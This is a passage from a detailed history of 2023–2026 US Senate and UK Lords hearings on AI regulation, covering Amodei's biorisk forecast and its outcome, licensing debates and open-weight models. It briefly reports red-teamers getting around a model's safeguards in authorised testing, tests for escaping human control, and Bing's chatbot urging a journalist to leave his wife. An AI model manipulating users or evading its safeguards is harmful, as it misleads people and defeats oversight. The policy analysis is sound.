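A bigger problem is that the formula measures the resources that go into a model, not what the model can do. A model with 400 times the effective training resources won't be 400 times better at biology, and the formula can't predict when it will acquire a particular skill. Amodei said that at OpenAI in 2018 he had helped document the trend of smooth improvement, and that he had seen it continue many times since. That was a good reason to expect better models, but a forecast about one dangerous ability needed evidence about that ability.

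Russell (2023) was less confident, writing in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to lead to AGI and that several conceptual breakthroughs were still needed. This didn't contradict Amodei's main warning, because a model could help someone misuse biology without being AGI.

### Three periods of risk

Amodei divided the risks of AI by when he expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy, already existed or soon would. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction. Long-term risks would come from systems that act with much more autonomy, and at the extreme included a threat to humanity as a whole.

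Amodei gave no date for the long-term risks and thought they were too abstract to make policy about directly. He thought work on nearer dangers would be good practice for dealing with them. He asked the subcommittee to concentrate on medium-term risks, especially those involving biology.

Amodei argued that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google and takes years of specialised training to acquire, and that this scarcity protects the public. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could supply the missing knowledge. He said current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards from developers and governments, AI would be able to fill in all of them.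 This would give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large biological attack.

This warning, like Altman's case for licensing, was about future models. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic executive, likewise wrote in *Jared Kaplan Statement*, a document on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, that the systems then available did not pose an "imminent concern" but that the groundwork for safety had to begin at once.

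Amodei was more emphatic at the end of the hearing, when Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do immediately. He told Hawley to target 2025 or 2026 for the biological risks, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". If there were no restraints by then on what people could do with AI, he said, "we're going to have a really bad time."

### The unpublished study

Amodei described the study only in outline and offered senators a more detailed private briefing. Anthropic had already briefed several government officials and people at private research institutes, whom he did not name, and he said all of them found the results disquieting.

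*Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, Anthropic's public summary, reports that the company spent more than 150 hours with the experts over the six months. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The experts learned to get around the model's safeguards. They used a version without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public products. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests and concluded that leading models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge.

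The 150 hours come to about six hours a week, or roughly one person's full-time work for a month. That was a modest amount of expert time for what Amodei called an intensive study, though Anthropic's own staff may have put in far more. More importantly, he gave the senators no scores comparing the current model with earlier or smaller ones, which are needed to extrapolate.

Russell cited some public evidence, an experiment in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used chatbots for an hour and obtained worrying information about potential pandemic agents. Anthropic was therefore not alone in finding a problem. But the results he quoted included no comparison with what the students could have found through a search engine, and obtaining information is much easier than using it successfully in a laboratory.

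### Amodei's three recommendations

Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models on companies' servers. He wanted stringent cybersecurity rules for developers of frontier models, including Anthropic, because a thief who copied a model would get its abilities without paying for training.

Hawley asked whether the US should restrict or ban chip components made in China. Amodei said he did not know much about that question and was more worried about American technology ending up in the wrong hands. When Hawley asked about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Amodei agreed that a very large fraction of chips passed through the island at some stage. He said moving production to the US would probably take five to seven years and needed to happen faster. By his own timetable, new factories would open too late to address the biological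 risk he had described. Controls on chip exports and better protection for models could take effect sooner.

His second recommendation was to require new models to pass safety tests during development and before release, with national security risks as the priority. Other tests could cover bias, misinformation, child safety and a system's ability to escape human control. In his oral statement, he added that outside groups and government security experts should carry out some of the tests.

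Testing at regular checkpoints during training would also make Altman's ability-based licences easier to apply while a model is still in development. The developer could find a dangerous ability partway through training and deal with it before continuing.

Amodei also acknowledged a drawback that Altman had not emphasised. Because AI systems were so hard to control, he wrote, there was "a real possibility" that rigorous standards would substantially slow AI development. He wrote that this might be necessary, but hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first to meet the standards. He did not mention the possible slowdown in his spoken statement, and no senator asked him about it. Blumenthal mentioned a pause only to say that he did not think it would happen, because companies were in a gold rush.

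The third recommendation was to fund the science of measurement. Amodei told Blumenthal that without good measurement, any regulatory system would be "a rubber stamp". He wrote that AI testing was much less developed than the testing of cars and aeroplanes, and that it was hard to discover all of a model's bad behaviour without releasing the model widely. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, oversee the testing. He also supported a proposed National AI Research Resource, which could pay for research on testing in the public interest.

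He was therefore asking Congress to make companies pass tests that mostly did not yet exist. A legal requirement would give companies a reason to develop better tests. But it would leave a regulator in a difficult position at first, because a company whose model passed a weak test could present the result as official evidence of safety.

Amodei predicted that some models would pass their tests and still turn out to be dangerous, "at least once" and perhaps repeatedly. He agreed that regulators would need a way to recall or modify them. He compared the state of AI testing to the early years of aviation and wanted rules that could change as people learned what caused AI systems to fail.

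Amodei was less clear about who would stop a company from releasing a model that failed. NIST develops standards and measurements but does not license products or punish firms. He told Hawley that he was "very agnostic" about whether to create a new agency or extend the powers of existing ones, as long as it happened quickly. OpenAI and IBM had disagreed on that question in May.

### Where Bengio and Russell went further

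Both professors supported independent testing and shared Amodei's sense of urgency, but they wanted stronger laws. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) called for licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems. Bengio wanted governments to ban powerful systems that were "not convincingly safe" and to criminalise the development of those with dangerous capabilities. He also proposed an international treaty and a United Nations agency similar to the IAEA.

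Bengio did not think regulation would be enough, because some people would ignore it. He wanted a network of secure laboratories in several countries to develop defences against AI systems that had escaped control or that criminals were using. He argued that non-profit organisations should ideally run the laboratories, so that commercial interests did not distort the work. He told Blumenthal that the right regulation might reduce the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. He said this figure came from his "calculations" but did not explain them, so senators could check it no better than they could check Amodei's forecast.

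Russell wanted a new agency and a rule for products already on sale. If a system did something unacceptable, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists make biological weapons, the government would remove it from the market until the company showed that the system would not do it again. He expected the threat of losing a product to make companies invest in understanding their own systems. Providers would have to prove safety, as in aviation and medicine, and Russell said "so be it" if nobody knew how to prove it.

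This would have been harder on Anthropic than Amodei's plan, because a company can prepare for a fixed set of tests but cannot, with today's methods, guarantee that a model will never misbehave. Amodei repeatedly cited constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model to follow written principles, as a way to make Claude safer. In his written testimony, Russell grouped it with other methods that improve safety after the fact and called them "highly porous". He wrote that if they were nuclear power plants, they would leak radioactivity continuously and often explode. None of the senators asked Amodei to respond.

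The three witnesses were closer on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei said the risks of those released so far were fairly limited but that larger ones were heading in a dangerous direction. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, change the model's behaviour and cut off users, but it can do none of this once the model is on other people's computers. Bengio thought governments could act immediately because only a few companies could train the largest models.

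Anthropic sold access to Claude and did not release its weights, so restrictions on open models would have mainly affected competitors such as Meta. Bengio had advocated open source throughout his career and had no comparable business to protect, so his agreement made Amodei's argument more credible.

### Questions about Google

Hawley used most of his first round to ask who controlled Anthropic. He began with Google, which he said owned a significant stake. Amodei confirmed that Google was an investor but said it controlled no board seats. He could not remember the stake's exact size but guessed it was in the "low double digits". Hawley cited press reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10% of the company, and Amodei said this sounded broadly correct.

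Hawley asked why nobody had publicised the deal when it happened. Amodei said he could not speak for Google, but Anthropic was also a party to the deal and could have announced it itself. He said the relationship was mainly about hardware, because Anthropic needed chips to train its models. The investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing. Google was therefore both an owner and an essential supplier, which arguably gave it more influence than its lack of a board seat suggested.

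Hawley then asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said this was not happening at present. Hawley pointed out that he had asked about plans, and Amodei said he couldn't speak to future possibilities. Hawley worried that Google could use the technology to hold people's attention and sell them products. He asked whether Anthropic told its model "not to help massive companies make a profit". Amodei described how the company trained Claude to follow ethical principles, and Hawley replied that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology.

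Hawley's questions about money were tougher than those Altman had faced in May. In response, Amodei gave a rough ownership figure and an account of the cloud deal. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed the role of large technology companies in smaller AI firms first among his topics. But Hawley did not connect Google's stake to Amodei's testimony by asking, for example, whether Google had seen the biology study or would benefit from the proposed tests.

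While answering Hawley's questions about personal data, Amodei said under oath that Anthropic did not train on "publicly available information". That was wrong, since Claude, like other large language models, learned from a great deal of public text on the web. It was probably a slip, and he may have meant private information, but nobody asked him to clarify.

Senator Blumenthal also extended Amodei's forecast to superhuman AI, saying he thought all the witnesses agreed it was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei had given two to three years for the biological risk and said again that truly autonomous models would probably take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio said the timing was very uncertain and could be a few years or a couple of decades.

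### How the forecast turned out

Amodei's forecast window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. The forecast is hard to score because he did not say how large a "substantial risk" was, and because it applied to a world without adequate safeguards. Companies did add safeguards, so the absence of an attack would not prove him wrong. Researchers can test part of the forecast by checking whether a model with its safeguards removed could give people the knowledge they lacked for an attack.

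Shortly before the window opened, Anthropic thought its models fell short of the level that would substantially raise risks to national security, according to Plushcap's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, a summary of a post by Anthropic's red team. But the company was becoming less certain. Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room*, which draws on an investigation by *TIME*, describes how team members spent hours studying test results and still did not know whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safe. Anthropic delayed the model's release by 10 days.

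In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It said it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, though it had not established that the model could. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The timing fits Amodei's forecast well, but both decisions were precautions under uncertainty, and Anthropic was in effect judging its own prediction. That September, Anthropic still used the word "potential" in the title of *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

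Controlled studies gave mixed results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 system card describes a trial in which people wrote plans to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in December 2025 that AI made non-experts several times more likely to write a workable plan for a difficult laboratory procedure.

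Practical work seems harder to teach through a chatbot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in summer 2025. The group asked 153 novices to carry out real laboratory tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, so the models gave no significant advantage. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but these differences could have been due to chance.

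Amodei was right that AI would soon provide much more help with dangerous biology, and roughly right about when leading companies would start to treat this as a serious risk. The evidence does not support his stronger claim that models might fill in all the missing steps, at least for the models of mid-2025. Those models came at the start of the period his forecast covered, and companies released considerably more capable ones before it ended. The Active Site result is therefore stronger evidence against the danger arriving early than against the forecast as a whole.

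### Confidential evidence from an interested party

Anthropic had a good reason to keep the details of its study private, since a list of the steps that AI could and could not help with would be useful to an attacker. But outsiders therefore could not check whether the results justified the forecast, and Anthropic stood to gain if senators believed it. Warning that its products might soon be dangerously capable also advertised their capability, and compulsory tests for dangerous abilities would suit a company that already ran such tests.

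Amodei told Congress that the industry might have to slow down, which went against his company's interest in selling models. This is evidence that he was sincere, but he could still have extrapolated badly.

Private briefings help only partly. A senator with no training in biology could learn what Anthropic had found but would struggle to judge it, and could not fully explain the evidence to colleagues or voters. The officials who found the results disquieting may have been well qualified, but reacting to a briefing is different from reviewing the data. A senator who accepted the offer would have done better to bring an independent biosecurity expert with the necessary security clearance.

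Anthropic could have publicly disclosed much of what a sceptical legislator needed to know without helping anyone build a weapon. Senators could have asked how many experts took part, whether Anthropic compared the model with a search engine, and how older models had performed. They could also have asked Amodei to put a probability on his "substantial risk" and to say what result by 2026 would show that he had been wrong.

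Referring to a conversation with Amodei, Blumenthal said Anthropic had tested Claude 2 with leading experts, while another company had apparently used graduate students. He asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise but declined to criticise other companies. He said it was more important that the tests could change as knowledge improved.

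A public body that can repeat the tests is a better solution than trust or private briefings. Its staff could examine a model without its safeguards, keep the dangerous details secret and tell a committee whether the company's conclusion was reasonable. They would still need the company's cooperation or a legal right of access. Amodei's proposal for government testing would have partly met this need and made Anthropic's later forecasts easier to check.

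Legislators could also start with measures that would be worthwhile even if the forecast was wrong. Blumenthal asked whether AI companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do. All three witnesses nodded, and Amodei said he saw no important trade-off with innovation. Funding NIST to improve its tests would also have cost little compared with the possible harm. Blocking a model's release would burden its developer and users much more, so legislators could reasonably ask for stronger evidence first.

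Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks so that senators could send written questions. Four senators had sent questions after the May hearing, but the contents page of the July record lists none.

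## September 2023: Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta on a Senate licensing plan

On 8 September 2023, just over six weeks after Amodei testified, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for an AI law, a short outline rather than a bill. Its main proposal was a licensing system for developers of advanced models, which gave WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) its headline. Blumenthal said in the announcement that "top industry executives and leading experts" would help to shape the legislation (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2023). Executives from Microsoft and NVIDIA testified about the framework four days later, and Meta's chief AI scientist appeared before another Senate committee the following week.

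### What the framework contained

The text published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office has five parts, most of which resemble suggestions senators or witnesses had made in May or July.

| Part | Main requirements | Similar ideas at the May and July hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Developers register with an independent oversight body, manage risks, test models before release and report serious incidents | Altman's licences and tests; incident reporting like that of airlines |
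| Liability | Regulators and injured people can take companies to court; Section 230 does not cover AI | Hawley's proposed right to sue |
| National security | Export controls and sanctions keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries | Amodei's call to secure the supply chain |
| Transparency | Developers disclose facts about training data, accuracy and safety; users learn when they are dealing with AI; researchers get access to data | Montgomery on disclosure; Marcus on access for scientists |
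| Consumers and children | People get notice of AI decisions and a right to human review; strict limits apply to generative AI involving children | Montgomery's rules for high-risk uses, in part |

Blumenthal said at the September hearing that he could tie the framework's proposals to comments by Altman and other witnesses. But he and Hawley had changed Altman's licensing proposal considerably. Altman wanted licences only for future models, while the framework gave GPT-4, which was already on sale, as an example of a model that would need one. The framework also covered high-risk uses such as facial recognition, however simple the model, which was closer to IBM's approach. The oversight body would carry out audits itself, whereas Altman had suggested using outside experts.

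People outside the companies had also suggested licensing. Bengio had called for licences in July. A month earlier, the executive director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had told a House committee that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

The framework would let individuals sue over violations, which IBM's Montgomery had opposed in writing. Hawley and Marcus had warned in May that companies might capture a regulator, so the framework included strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. It would also let state attorneys general enforce its rules.

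The framework did not address Amodei's request for research into better tests, and it did not define the "sophisticated" models that would need a licence. Ossoff had asked Altman in May where to set the threshold for licensing, and he asked the September witnesses the same question.

### Microsoft's licence to deploy

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, testified on 12 September with William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer NVIDIA, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Smith endorsed the framework almost without reservation, calling it "a strong and positive step" in written testimony quoted in America's Newspapers' *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*. The only addition he wanted was more on the benefits of AI, such as cheaper and better government services.

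Smith explained more clearly than Altman what the licence would permit. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Ossoff asked whether a company would need a licence to train a model, to sell access to one or to use one in a product. Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy, and compared the developer to Boeing, which must get a new aircraft certified before an airline can fly it. He said the developer might also have to tell the authority when a training run began and ended.

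This avoided the problem of judging a model's abilities before training, but a company could build a dangerous model without a licence, and someone could steal it before the certification tests.

Blumenthal liked the comparison with aviation. He said that after the Boeing 737 MAX crashed, airlines around the world looked to the United States to approve the redesigned plane. But the MAX is also a warning about licensing, because before the two crashes, which killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees.

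Smith could not say which models should need a licence. He told Ossoff that this was one of the critical questions and that people in industry, government and universities were still working on it. He gave the example of a cheap open-source model from a university that does only four things well, one of them helping to create a new virus. A threshold based on size or cost would miss it. But he also said the rules should not be so demanding that only a few big companies could get a licence.

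Smith also called for licences for cloud infrastructure providers, which rent out computing power in the data centres where models run, according to Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023). These companies would have to know who their customers were, as banks do. This made some sense as a safety measure, because a cloud company is well placed to notice a customer using the many chips needed to train an advanced model. It would do little about a small model running on someone's own computer.

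These rules would have suited Microsoft, which had one of the world's largest cloud businesses and sold access to OpenAI's models. It could easily afford to comply, and if advanced models had to run in licensed data centres, more developers would have to rent space from Microsoft or one of its few large rivals. Smith suggested a similar arrangement for exports, in which NVIDIA could sell chips to some countries if the chips went to a trusted company's licensed data centre.

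On the same day, a trade group that includes Microsoft asked for much lighter regulation. Duball and LaCasse report in *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation* that Victoria Espinel, the head of BSA | The Software Alliance, told a Senate Commerce subcommittee that Congress should require companies to have risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. Companies would do both themselves.

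### Hawley's questions to Smith

Hawley thanked Smith for answering questions in public, then questioned him more aggressively than any senator had questioned Altman or Amodei. He asked Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13 and to introduce a reliable age check. He reminded Smith that the chatbot had urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Smith replied that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system and that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day. He also said a chatbot could help an eighth-grader with algebra.

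Hawley said this amounted to asking parents to trust Microsoft. "I'm not asking for trust," Smith said. "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed, and Smith said he meant the one in the framework.

Smith reasonably declined to set company policy during a hearing. But the question was about a product that children could already use, and he answered it by pointing to a law that Congress had not written, when Microsoft could have raised the age limit without one.

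Hawley then turned to China, where Microsoft had research centres and about 10,000 employees. He asked about a database of 10 million faces that Microsoft had released in 2016 and later withdrawn, and said China had used it to train facial recognition software. Smith said he was not familiar with that and offered to send information. He said China provided only 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue, but he would not agree to close the research centres. His written replies to Hawley are in the official record, which the Government Publishing Office printed in 2025.

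### NVIDIA's case against controlling models

Dally accepted that AI services in high-risk fields might need licences, but he wanted the rules to depend on the application. A model that chooses a medical procedure can kill someone, while one that controls a building's temperature can at worst make people uncomfortable and waste power. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction". He thought people could stay in control by keeping a human between a model's output and anything that could cause serious harm.

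Dally's advice is good for a power grid but much less useful when the output is information, because the person who receives it may want to cause harm. Amodei was warning about this kind of misuse when he raised biological weapons, and Dally's argument did not cover it.

He also argued that it was too late to control who could build AI. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," he said, because developers had published their algorithms and released many models. He told Ossoff that even a very large model would fit on a USB drive, and that people who could not create models in the United States would create them elsewhere. He therefore thought that governments could effectively regulate only the use and deployment of AI.

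Dally said that no nation or company controlled a "chokepoint" in AI development. He was right about finished models, but creating a new frontier model still took thousands of advanced chips, most of which came from NVIDIA. Altman had told the same subcommittee in May that the chips were scarce and that this gave the US power over other countries. Dally himself suggested that American platforms might be the most efficient and easiest to use.

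Dally had a better argument about the long term. Programmers write software for whichever chips are standard, so if export controls pushed foreign customers to another supplier, programmers would start writing for that supplier's chips and the US could lose its lead. Controls might therefore work for a few years but weaken American influence later. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the next few years are, and Dally thought the extreme risks were imaginary.

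His position suited NVIDIA's business. The company sold chips to thousands of AI developers and gained from having more of them, at home and abroad. The Biden administration had restricted sales of some advanced chips to China in October 2022, and the framework proposed further limits.

Smith disagreed with Dally on exports. He said he did not want to look back after retirement and say Microsoft had done something bad because otherwise "somebody else would have". Yet he had used a similar argument to defend Microsoft's data centres in China to Hawley, saying that without them American firms there would have to store their data with a Chinese company.

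### Hartzog on half measures

Hartzog, who had no product to defend, wanted much stronger laws than either executive. He told the subcommittee that transparency, reducing bias and ethical principles were worthwhile but only "half measures". He later defined a half measure as a necessary but insufficient step that gives the illusion of action and leaves financial incentives unchanged. He put audits, assessments and certifications in the same category, because companies can turn them into box-checking exercises.

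He wanted the law to regulate how companies design AI systems and to impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality towards the people whose data they use. He also wanted to ban some uses, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public places. He thought lawmakers who went straight to guardrails were failing to ask whether a system should exist at all.

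The framework's licensing rules relied largely on procedures of the kind Hartzog distrusted. A company could keep its licence by maintaining the right programmes, even if they achieved little. The right to sue was closer to what he wanted, since a company would pay for the harm it caused regardless of its paperwork. His bans would have been simpler to enforce than a licence, but they addressed known abuses and would not have covered a general-purpose model with a dangerous new ability.

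Smith said in his opening statement that Hartzog was right about half measures. When Hirono asked what the term meant, Smith said people would have to define it, but he bet everyone could agree that half measures were not good enough. No senator asked him whether Microsoft would accept Hartzog's bans. Blumenthal ended the hearing by calling for "full measures, not half measures", a phrase that anyone could by then endorse without committing to a policy.

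Kennedy thought senators were not nearly ready to write a comprehensive bill and would probably take "baby steps". He favoured his own short bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, which would give consumers the right to know when content came from AI and who owned the system.

### Meta's case for open models

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, testified to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) argued that sharing current models openly would make AI both safer and more widely available. He disagreed with Bengio, with whom he had shared the Turing Award and who had supported restrictions on open-weight models in July.

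LeCun thought of a basic model as infrastructure, like the open-source software that runs much of the internet. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2024), the official record, he said such models are not very useful until someone adapts them for a particular job. If they are open, many more people can build on them and find their faults. He also thought openness would help the US stay ahead, because American companies adopted new ideas quickly.

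For that last point he drew on another witness, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding's research suggested that China was better at making breakthroughs in AI than at spreading them through its economy. By his count, China had 29 universities that met a basic standard for training AI engineers, compared with 159 in the US. But Ding did not fully share LeCun's conclusion, since he supported openness for basic architecture but was "less convinced" about specific, powerful models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still let researchers use it and set rules for everyone. He pointed out that developers in China could not use ChatGPT.

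The committee's chair, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that releasing models helped foreign governments as well as start-ups and hobbyists. LeCun's talk of democratising access reminded him of early social media companies, which had promised the same thing and left guardrails for later. Warner saw one advantage in openness, that more outsiders could test a model. But Meta could not fix copies that people had already downloaded.

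LeCun described Meta's precautions. It had offered its first LLaMA model only to vetted researchers. Before releasing Llama 2 more widely, it had removed the most toxic material from the training data, and a separate team had spent thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave. He said that open language models had been available for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far". This was fair evidence about those models, but little evidence about more capable ones.

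He did not mention that someone had leaked the first LLaMA model online in March, about a week after its release. Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta in June about the leak. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, asked about the Chinese company Alibaba, which was offering Llama 2 through its cloud service. LeCun said Alibaba did this outside China and that Meta did not operate in China.

Ossoff asked LeCun what he wanted Congress to do. LeCun said the law should neither require open models nor regulate them "out of existence". He expected people would eventually get most of their information through AI assistants, and he thought it would be too dangerous for one company to own those assistants. This is a serious objection to licensing, because if only a few companies can meet the conditions, a licence could protect the public from dangerous models while giving those companies great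 power over what people read and learn.

Meta made most of its money from advertising, so it could give models away without losing its main income. Free models also put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which charged for access, and encouraged outsiders to improve tools that Meta used. Meta would have found it hard to comply with a licence that made developers responsible for a model after release. The following month LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). LeCun's employer had as clear an interest in loose rules as the three men had in strict ones.

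LeCun was an expert on the science but not on Meta's policies. When Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked whether Meta could support his bill requiring companies to test their AI for harmful bias, LeCun agreed with the bill's principles and offered to put Wyden in touch with colleagues. Meta answered the committee's written questions in January 2024, almost four months after the hearing.

### The closed forum

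The best-known executives did not testify at these hearings. On 13 September they attended the first AI Insight Forum, a private meeting organised by Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and the Senate majority leader. The guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. More than 60 senators took part, according to the law firm Kramer Levin. Warner later said there were 22 guests, including people from civil society.

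Hawley objected that the forum gave monopolists a chance to shape the rules in their favour. Blumenthal said it would help educate senators and complement the public hearings, though he hoped some of the guests would also testify before his subcommittee.

The secrecy mattered because the forum lacked the checks that apply to a hearing. The guests took no oath, and there was no public transcript that rivals, journalists or voters could search for mistakes. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, a question broad enough that Dally and Hartzog could both have said yes.

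Companies could choose which of their remarks to publish. Meta released *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), in which he says that Meta supports open models but that "we're not zealots about this". Six days later, LeCun named the same two main issues, safety and access, to the Intelligence Committee, and one of his sentences about access was almost identical to Zuckerberg's. Senators were therefore hearing Meta's corporate position as well as a scientist's opinion. Warner and Ding could at least challenge that position in public at the hearing.

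Schumer held eight more forums that autumn. In May 2024 he and three other senators, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, published a roadmap for AI policy based on the forums. The senators called for the government to work towards spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. They asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require testing before release and to study the differences between open and closed models, but they did not propose licences or a new regulator. The questions Ossoff had put to Smith and LeCun were still unanswered eight months later. Without transcripts of the forums, outsiders cannot tell how much of the roadmap came from the company chiefs.

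### From a licence to an evaluation

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023 (Inside Privacy, 2023). He and Hawley appear never to have introduced the whole framework as a bill. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed it as not enacted in an entry based on a copy from September 2024 (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). The subcommittee held another AI hearing that month. The witnesses included former employees of OpenAI and Google but no current executives (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024).

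On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already handles secret work on nuclear weapons. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part before releasing them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

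The bill would require developers to submit models for testing, but the models would not need to pass, and there would be no independent licensing body. Officials would learn what a model could do, and Congress could decide later whether to give anyone the power to block such models. This partly addressed Amodei's 2023 point that regulation without good measurement would be a rubber stamp. But if the tests revealed a serious danger, the programme itself would give officials no clear power to stop the release.

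The new bill also defined which models it would cover, which the framework had not done. It would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, about five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4. GPT-4, the senators' own example in 2023, would therefore have been exempt, and the bill was closer to Altman's original idea of regulating only more powerful models. But the threshold would not cover the small, dangerous model that Smith had described to Ossoff.

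The Risk Evaluation Act left out most of the framework's other parts, including the rules on consumers and exports, and had not become law by December 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal addressed one of those parts separately in October 2025, when they introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

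## 2023–2024: British committees on regulating frontier models

On 12 September 2023, the day Brad Smith, in Washington, endorsed licences for advanced AI, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held the first hearing of its inquiry into large language models. These models learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on them. The committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell, asked how the models would develop over the next three years and how the British government should respond. It questioned 41 witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence.

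The government had already decided not to pass an AI law for the time being. In its White Paper of March 2023, it asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the government early access to their models for safety research. The peers therefore had to judge whether existing regulators and voluntary commitments would be enough.

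### Stability AI and the government's testers

The only company witness at the first hearing was Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a British company best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The company released models for others to download and adapt. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day records Brooks saying that GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million to develop, which almost no newcomer could afford, and that a firm could avoid most of that cost by starting from an open model. Stability AI had adapted Meta's Llama 2 within days, and people had downloaded the result about 300,000 times in a month.

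Brooks asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". He said the digital economy had ended up with one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers, and AI could become just as concentrated. Such a policy would have helped Stability AI, which competed with much richer companies. But he expected that developers of the most powerful models would have to evaluate them robustly before release. He admitted that open models spread responsibility thinly, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build the product.

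Ian Hogarth spoke for the government at the same hearing. He chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. He thought companies had made an earnest effort to test their own models, citing OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card, but said the state could not keep relying on them to mark "their own homework". Senator Blumenthal had warned in May that companies would easily outmaneuver a regulator without scientists. When Hogarth arrived 11 weeks before the hearing, the department responsible for AI had one researcher with a background in machine learning. The taskforce had since recruited 10 people with expertise in frontier AI, some of whom could have earned ten times as much in the private sector.

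Hogarth was sceptical about the motives of both sides in the dispute over open models. Developers of closed models keep their training data secret, and their early lead brings in money that helps them stay ahead. But he said companies that release open models have a business strategy too. A company can give away one layer of technology to undermine a rival that charges for it, and earn money from another layer. Google had done something similar with its Android phone software to catch up with Apple.

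He also had a possible conflict of interest, as an investor in AI companies. He told the committee that he had reviewed every investment with the department's most senior official and was selling some valuable shares to take an unpaid job. Stowell praised his commitment but suggested that the department publish the steps it had taken.

### Microsoft's licences and Meta's objection

The inquiry's most direct argument between companies came on 14 November, two weeks after the government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The witnesses were Owen Larter, a public policy director in Microsoft's responsible AI team, and Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy. Stowell opened by saying she wanted to hear how the companies' different business models affected their views on regulation.

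The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for the session records that Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer who had run the telecoms company TalkTalk, asked Larter what regulation he wanted. He divided the technology into three layers:

- For applications, such as a chatbot or a system that helps decide who gets a loan, existing regulators should apply existing law.
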